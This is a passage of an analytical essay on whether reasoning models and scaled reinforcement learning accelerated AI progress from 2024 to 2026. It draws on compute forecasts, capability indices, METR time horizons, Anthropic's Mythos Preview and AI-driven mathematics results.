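Drawing out an ability and creating one therefore differ partly in degree. In most ordinary training runs, reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found. Under good conditions, it also built procedures that the base model had almost no chance of producing. In both cases, it started from skills that earlier training had supplied. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence in chess-playing models. A model's pre-training loss predicted its performance after reinforcement learning, and models with more pre-training improved faster.

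This makes reasoning training look like a second stage of the existing paradigm. Yue and colleagues contrast it with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and kept improving without an obvious limit. A language model that learned to reason without first training on human text would be a much clearer break from that paradigm. But none of the experiments described here used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they give only weak evidence about the much larger systems that solved open problems in mathematics in 2026.

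### A burst of computation

Even if reasoning training only draws out existing skills, it could speed up AI progress for as long as developers can keep scaling it. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much training computation for o3 as for o1, and it released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI interpreted the figure as covering only reasoning training, and considered what would happen if the computation used for it kept growing tenfold every three to five months. It would increase 250-fold to 10,000-fold in a year, while total computation for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

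Reasoning training could grow so fast only because it started small, as Amodei had pointed out. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reasoning training used about 6 × 10^23 operations, or a fifth of what DeepSeek had used for pre-training. DeepSeek's own cost figures imply 5%. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10^26 operations, at least 170 times Epoch AI's figure for R1. Starting from R1's level, reasoning training would catch up with them in about 8 to 15 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute.

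OpenAI's charts suggested that each tenfold increase in this training brought a similar gain in accuracy. Developers would get three such gains a year if they increased the training tenfold every four months, but each gain would take about 20 months if growth slowed to fourfold a year. If computation was the main cause of progress, reasoning models would therefore bring a one-off jump spread over a year or two, followed by a return to roughly the old rate of improvement.

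Epoch AI was cautious about this forecast. Developers might run out of suitable problems even sooner, and the training might not carry over to work that is hard to check. But reasoning models might keep improving quickly after growth in computation slowed, if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains so far.

### How much comes from longer answers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, was more pessimistic in two analyses from October 2025. He first asked how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from longer answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could reason at different lengths, so he compared it with an earlier Sonnet model, which he assumed was its base. He measured how far the new model was ahead when both wrote equally long answers, and how much more it gained by writing answers up to 30 times as long:

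| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of the MATH test | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice version of the AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The earlier model could not have gained 28 points just by writing more, because it had not learned to make good use of a long answer. Training and length together produced most of the improvement, and Ord recognised that the training had made the longer answers useful. His division of the gain between training and length matters mainly for costs, because a company pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

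Ord then compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1. Using 100 times as much computation to answer questions raised accuracy on the AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, and he found similar slopes for other models and tests. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much training computation.

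Such increases were cheap while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He concluded that developers might have one more cheap tenfold increase left, and that later gains from computation would come mostly from longer, more expensive answers.

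The millionfold figure is very rough, because Ord combined several approximate conversion rates between kinds of computation. It also assumes that training methods stay as inefficient as they were in 2024 and 2025. But the slopes give some support to the view that reasoning models changed how developers run AI more than how it learns. A paradigm includes both, so this would still be a partial shift, though it makes the best performance expensive to use widely.

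### Predictable curves and their ceilings

Ord and Epoch AI had to rely on a few charts that companies had published for other purposes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran a systematic study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip. They found that accuracy on unseen problems from the same collection followed an S-shaped curve:

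$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*₀ is the starting accuracy, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the midpoint of 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, with *B* equal to 1. Extending training to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 16 points, bringing accuracy to 56%, and extending it to a million adds only 3 more, bringing accuracy to just under 60%.

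In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, with 3.5 times as many training steps as ProRL. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Returns from reinforcement learning had begun to look predictable from smaller runs, as they are in pre-training. This suggests that any surprise came when developers discovered the method, and that scaling it afterwards was fairly smooth.

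Most changes to the training recipe only affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling itself. Computing the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. Many small improvements of this kind could keep progress going without a new paradigm, much as Hanson expected in 2008.

Each ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one test, not to the approach as a whole. Training a better base model produces a new curve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that a much larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning.

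The middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic scale, which also makes it hard to tell where the curve will flatten. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that added programming problems flattened. Both kinds of forecast worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. Ord extended such a line by a factor of 10,000, far beyond what these experiments tested.

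### What happened to the predicted slowdown

The computation used for reasoning training caught up with that used for pre-training about when Epoch AI expected. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart suggesting that it had already spent as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 the later stages of training had begun to overtake pre-training. Developers can therefore no longer increase reinforcement learning tenfold every few months without increasing their total computing budgets almost as fast.

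The best models nevertheless kept improving quickly, as the rise in FrontierMath scores from o3 to GPT-6 Astra shows. Returns to reinforcement learning itself had not obviously collapsed either. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta, when introducing its Muse Spark model in April 2026, reported that training scores were still rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

The forecasts were therefore more accurate about computation than about ability. Epoch AI had noted that data and algorithms might matter more than computation. Larger base models, better training recipes and longer answers could also have contributed to the improvement in 2026. Leading companies publish little about how they divide their training budgets, so outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning.

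## 2024 to 2026: whether reasoning models broke the trend

Researchers can still use published test scores to check whether AI progress as a whole departed from its earlier trend when reasoning models arrived. Some compare a reasoning model with its predecessor and convert the improvement into an equivalent increase in computation. Others plot the best models' scores over time and look for a jump or bend in the line.

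### How much computation the method was worth

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning, which is how many times more pre-training computation the old method would have needed to match the new method's result. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the test scores of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, along with the amount of computation that went into pre-training each.
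2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for any amount of pre-training.
3. Take a reasoning model's score and read off how much pre-training would have produced it.
4. Divide that amount by the computation that went into the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

Suppose a model scores 50%, and would score 75% with ten times the pre-training compute, 90% with a hundred times and 96% with a thousand times. If reasoning raises its score to 75%, the compute-equivalent gain is 10, and if reasoning raises it to 90%, the gain is 100. At high scores, a difference of a few points changes the estimate tenfold, so estimates vary widely.

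On the science test GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for two mathematics tests and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch AI thought these reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training computation than their counterparts.

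Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the gain from training from the gain from thinking time. The two contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. Toby Ord had attributed most of the same model's improvement to longer answers. One reason for the difference is that Ord compared answers of equal length, while Epoch AI credited training with all of the new model's gain without extended thinking, even though the new model wrote two to three times as much as the old one in that mode.

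Epoch AI described parts of its own method as "quite suspicious". The total depends on how long the model thinks, and outsiders had to guess which models shared a base. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data. The curve also doesn't account for other improvements in methods from one model to the next, which makes extra pre-training look more productive than it was and may make the gain from reasoning look too small.

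To convert the gain into years, one needs a rate of ordinary progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that training computation grew 4.5-fold a year and that better methods cut the computation needed threefold a year. Together they make effective compute grow 13.5-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equals

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(4.5 \times 3)} \approx 0.88 \text{ years},$$

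or about 11 months. The full range of 1 to 100 runs from no progress at all to 21 months. The threefold figure comes from how well models predict text, so it doesn't already include the gain from reasoning. Redwood Research's own guesses were 3.5-fold for future growth in computation and 4.5-fold for methods, which would make the gain worth ten months.

The gain from reasoning is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which would be about 200 billion-fold at a rate of 13.5-fold a year. The transformer is a more useful comparison. Epoch AI thought the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. That view is consistent with the 2024 estimate of 7.2-fold for the transformer, but not with later experiments that put it at 91-fold or more.

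### A scale built from many tests

A single test is a poor guide to several years of progress, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They model the score of model *m* on test *b* as

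$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

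This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose there are two tests, one easy and one hard, and α is 1 for both. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, and model B scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. B is then 2.2 units more capable than A, and the hard test is 2.2 units harder than the easy one. If model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, it is one unit above B and 3.2 above A.

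The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any straight-line rise in scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The main weakness is that one number can't describe every skill. Claude models, for example, tend to do better at programming than their overall capability predicts, and worse at working out where a photograph was taken.

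Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as before. But their method for detecting an acceleration was unreliable. On artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Testing curves on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied a stricter test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark. METR evaluates AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

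For each measure, Epoch AI tried eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best
- five smooth curves that grow steeper, from one that speeds up very gradually to one that becomes infinite at a finite date.

It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. This penalises a flexible curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly.

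On three of the four measures, the two separate lines gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts, with no sign of acceleration.

The test still benefits from some hindsight. Epoch AI chose its eight curves knowing that reasoning models had done well, and nobody in early 2024 could have fitted a line to models that did not yet exist. The result shows that the split describes the period well, but not that a forecaster could have used it to predict the change.

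### Why the gains cluster in mathematics and programming

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Answers in both fields can be checked, which suits reinforcement learning, and companies have worked hard to improve their models in both.

WeirdML also tests programming, so the subject can't be the whole explanation. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

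In its earlier work on compute-equivalent gain, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on all the benchmarks it tracked. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the rest. It barely helped with writing creative fiction or identifying where photographs were taken, tasks that are harder to check or receive less attention from developers, but it did help on a test of visual physics. Several reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 at giving creative answers to open-ended questions, although GPT-4.5 was probably trained with more computation and had a reputation for good writing.

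How easily answers can be checked therefore explains some of the pattern, but not all of it. It also affects which tests exist, because researchers prefer questions they can mark reliably. Benchmark averages will tend to favour reasoning models for that reason alone. The evidence of acceleration is much stronger for work with checkable answers than for other work people might want AI to do.

### Whether the trend changed too early

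The acceleration in the ECI began before reasoning models existed, so they can't have caused it. An analysis by Epoch AI of data up to December 2025 estimated that progress sped up from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. The 90% interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is also before their release.

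But the method itself could have produced an early date. It required the lines before and after the bend to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate lines for reasoning models and other models. If the line for reasoning models is extended backwards, it crosses the other in about February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available. A method that has to join the two lines will tend to place the bend near that crossing, even if the real change was a jump in September 2024.

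Non-reasoning models had also started improving faster, though. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, their best score rose by only 1.4 points. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 had raised it by another 10. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, but the larger gain suggests that developers were also making progress in other ways. Some of that progress may have come indirectly from reasoning, since a model can learn from another model's answers. DeepSeek's V3, for example, learned partly from an earlier version of R1.

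Developers also increased reinforcement learning, let models write out long reasoning, and spent more computation on each answer, all within the same few months. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also includes the effects of larger computers, better data and anything else that improved after early 2025. Progress after reasoning models arrived may therefore have been faster than reasoning alone would have made it.

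A sudden change is also hard to distinguish from a gradual one. The April 2026 study found that several smooth accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two lines. In an invented example, one index starts at 0 and rises by 6 points a year for two years, then by 14 points a year. Another follows the smooth curve 4*t* + 1.5*t*², where *t* is time in years. The two never differ by more than 2 points in the first four years.

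| Year | Line with a sudden bend | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 26 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 68 | 78 |

For four years the two curves never differ by more than two points, which is less than the uncertainty in many ECI scores. Two years later they are ten points apart, so the choice between them matters much more for forecasts than for describing the past. If progress has been accelerating smoothly, there may have been no break in 2024, and the rate should keep rising even without a new paradigm.

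### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizons give another measure of progress over the same period. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the times for some tasks. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at each task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

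A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These are METR's original figures for models that set or approached the record, as Epoch AI collected them:

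| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5 |
| GPT-4, updated | November 2023 | No | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 |
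| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 |

METR's trend shows no jump in September 2024, when o1-preview was released. The largest proportional increase that year came in June, from a model without reasoning training, and an updated version of that model beat o1-preview in October. In May 2025 Redwood Research called the move to reasoning models a "small paradigm shift" and remarked on how smooth the trend had stayed. It suggested that the effects of individual new approaches average out, as they do in many industries.

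Growth in time horizons did speed up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold a year).

The figures for recent years depend heavily on the choice of tasks. With the earlier set, METR found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

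Equal steps in time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty generally rose with the time people needed, but tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took a much larger improvement. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may be due to how time horizon measures ability.

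This matters more for individual steps than for the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its time horizon, and rescaled the results for comparison, the points almost matched METR's original graph.

### The record at the start of 2026

In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (as later corrected). *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a forecaster, explains why this was a surprise. The long-run trend implied a record of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year, and the forecaster had guessed 24. At the old doubling rate, the best models would have reached 12 hours in about August, so Opus 4.6 was roughly half a year early.

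The 12-hour figure is not precise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that it falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the small share of tasks that are public. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered it by up to 35%, and allowing for errors in the task times might reduce it by 25% to 40%, though METR considered that adjustment very uncertain. The strongest models could already do most of the tasks, which left few that were hard enough to measure them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

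Progress looks less dramatic by a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, pointed out that this length barely grew after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3, and then seemed to return to its earlier rate. That pattern looks more like a one-off gain from scaling up reinforcement learning than a lasting acceleration.

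Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth was about to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that its midpoint, where growth begins to slow, had already passed in June. They also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for the abilities of the base model and one for reasoning, which are multiplied to give the time horizon. On this account, the base models began to level off in late 2024, and the trend continued because reasoning had arrived as a new method.

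The simpler curve failed almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the longest horizon at this curve's midpoint, June 2025, was about an hour and a half, which implied a ceiling of three to four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, and even the lowest of its main estimates for Opus 4.6 was above that ceiling. The two-part model is harder to rule out with data from early 2026 because it follows METR's exponential trend until about July of that year. But Ge and colleagues judged both models by how well they matched the data used to fit them, and presented their work as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

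Their idea that new methods take over as old ones fade is still useful, because it describes another way a few large ideas can produce a smooth trend.

### A small jump and a steeper slope

The ECI can be used to estimate directly how much of the change was a jump and how much was faster progress. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 when the first reasoning model came out, and the line for other models was at 132.6. The line for other models rose by about 6.4 points a year, so the 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress. This is close to the 11-month estimate from the compute-equivalent gain, which used a different method but some of the same test scores.

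DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same base model. R1 scored 139.7 on the index and V3 scored 133.1, a difference of 6.6 points, or about a year of progress at the old rate.

All three figures are rough. Epoch AI's expected range for a new reasoning model in September 2024 overlaps with its range for other models. The old rate is also open to dispute, because Epoch AI started this line at GPT-4, which was followed by more than a year of slow progress. Epoch AI had measured a rate of 8.3 points a year using data going back to December 2021, and at that rate the initial jump would equal only about seven months of progress.

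The steeper slope soon mattered more than the initial jump. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, and by June 2026 their trend line had reached 162, while the old line would have reached about 144. That 18-point gap equals nearly three years of progress at the old rate, and about three-quarters of it comes from the faster growth after September 2024. Nobody can know how non-reasoning models would have progressed if developers had kept concentrating on them, so the size of this gap is more speculative than that of the initial jump.

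The data support a small one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and a change in the rate of progress from then on, but not a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, or even two.

The faster growth may be temporary. Epoch AI expected growth to return to its old rate once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation. *METR Time Horizons* later predicted the same and put the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, or roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate. The ECI showed no slowdown by June 2026, when the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was still on the steeper line.

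## 2026: sudden gains on some measures and what caused them

Epoch AI's index stayed on its steeper line in 2026, but two other measures rose much faster than expected. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's own trend. Over the following months, AI began to solve many famous mathematics problems. No laboratory announced a new paradigm in either case. A new idea, a larger model or AI-assisted research could each have produced the gains, and the companies have kept much of the evidence private.

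### Five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the technical report on Mythos Preview, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Earlier Claude models had improved by about 13.6 points a year on this scale. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was about 5.8 points above their line, and

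$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \approx 0.43 \text{ years},$$

or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released days later, was only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the normal error.

Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is uncertain, and any rate of progress based on it is even more uncertain. Anthropic fitted two joined lines to its models' scores and compared their slopes. The later slope was 1.86 times the earlier one when the lines met at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times when they met at Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was released only two months before Mythos Preview, so the larger figure depends almost entirely on that one model. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects to all such calculations because nobody has a scale on which each point stands for the same amount of ability. On that view, the index can show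 that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.7, but not how much better.

The jump almost disappears on Epoch AI's public index. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale and put Mythos Preview at about 161, which was on trend. Epoch AI's later trend line for reasoning models was at about 159 in early April, so a score of 161 would be less than two months ahead of it. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high.

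A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that the conversion starts from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent test. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks overstate the model's ability, the converted score will too. The conversion mainly changes which models Mythos Preview is compared with, from earlier Claude models in Anthropic's chart to the best models from every company in the public index. Both results can be right if Anthropic had been behind its competitors on this scale and then caught up, which would be a jump for Anthropic but not for AI as a whole.

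The gain was also larger in some skills than in others. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A broad index averages a gain like this with smaller gains elsewhere, so it can stay on trend while one important ability jumps.

### A larger model, secret research or help from AI

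Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. Price is weak evidence of size, because a company can charge more for a model with no equal. But if Anthropic did make an unusually large increase in scale, it reached these abilities earlier than it otherwise would have, and it could not keep making increases of that size. Todd thinks this and chance are the two most plausible explanations for the sudden gains.

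Opus 4.7's score somewhat supports the explanation that the gains came from model size. If Anthropic had found a method that improved every model, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But its training may have begun before the method was ready, or the method may work best in large models, as the transformer did.

Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had not significantly helped them. It did not describe the advance, because the details were "research-sensitive". One or more new ideas may therefore have contributed to the jump, but outsiders can't tell whether they were small refinements or something closer to a new way of learning.

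AI assistance is the least likely explanation for the April result. In an informal survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Todd cites an estimate of 1.6-fold and calculates that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold, since research also needs computation. At that rate, two months of work would produce about two and a half months of progress, but Todd estimates the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at about six months of progress. Anthropic also did the research behind Mythos Preview with the help of earlier, weaker models.

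### Faster research by the autumn

The case for AI assistance as a cause became stronger later in the year. From August to October, a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

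Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

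METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be adding about 0.7 years of progress, at the old rate, each year. METR also thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's statement that people made the advance behind Mythos Preview. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. This is evidence against scale as the main cause of the faster rate, though one unusually large model could still account for much of the jump in April.

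The evidence that Mythos Preview was part of a faster trend rather than a one-off jump comes from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate of progress. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, scores keep rising faster than before, which Mowshowitz considers enough to rule out a single jump.

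Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public wording has also been disputed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

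Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no similar speed-up in seven public records of algorithmic progress, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware. The results may differ because laboratories keep their best discoveries private, or because large gains on a single piece of code add little to research as a whole.

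METR's time horizons for public models also show rapid growth, but no new jump. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. This rate is between METR's January estimates for growth since 2023 and since 2024, although METR had added longer and harder tasks since January. The best public models could now complete, half the time, tasks that take people up to 27 hours.

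*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a model's true horizon could differ from the estimate by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human times were consistently too high or too low.

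Progress was weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on choosing good questions, these weaknesses could limit how much AI speeds it up.

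### A wave of solved problems

AI was visibly improving at mathematics before its gains became dramatic. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the Olympiad results of July 2025, although those problems had known answers and it was unclear whether the skill would carry over to research. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that by late March 2026, AI tools had helped solve about 50 of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of these were obscure, and others had received little attention.

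In August, METR's review of discoveries still found only weak evidence of faster progress on well-known lists of open problems. AI had helped solve three problems from five such lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which a mathematician working with Claude Fable disproved in three or more dimensions. OpenAI had also just published solutions to ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. An internal version of its next model, Astra, found them for at most about $2,000 each. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026).

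On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved. One paper proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, cannot lie in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The mathematician Tim Santens said he had considered such a result "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis.

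djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year, and the 32 were more than all the resolutions from 1992 to 2025 combined. At the record rate, the six-month total would have taken eight years. At the average rate for that period, it would have taken more than 34 years. The gain therefore passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump on the average rate, but not on the record rate.

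Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so a search for easy counterexamples doesn't explain the gains. Many of the proofs relied on familiar tools. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a technique from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The zeta function proof, by its own description, makes two existing methods compatible. New combinations of known techniques can solve famous problems, so the results don't require a new kind of reasoning.

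OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how they trained these models, but OpenAI has said that almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation. They note that OpenAI released the prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs.

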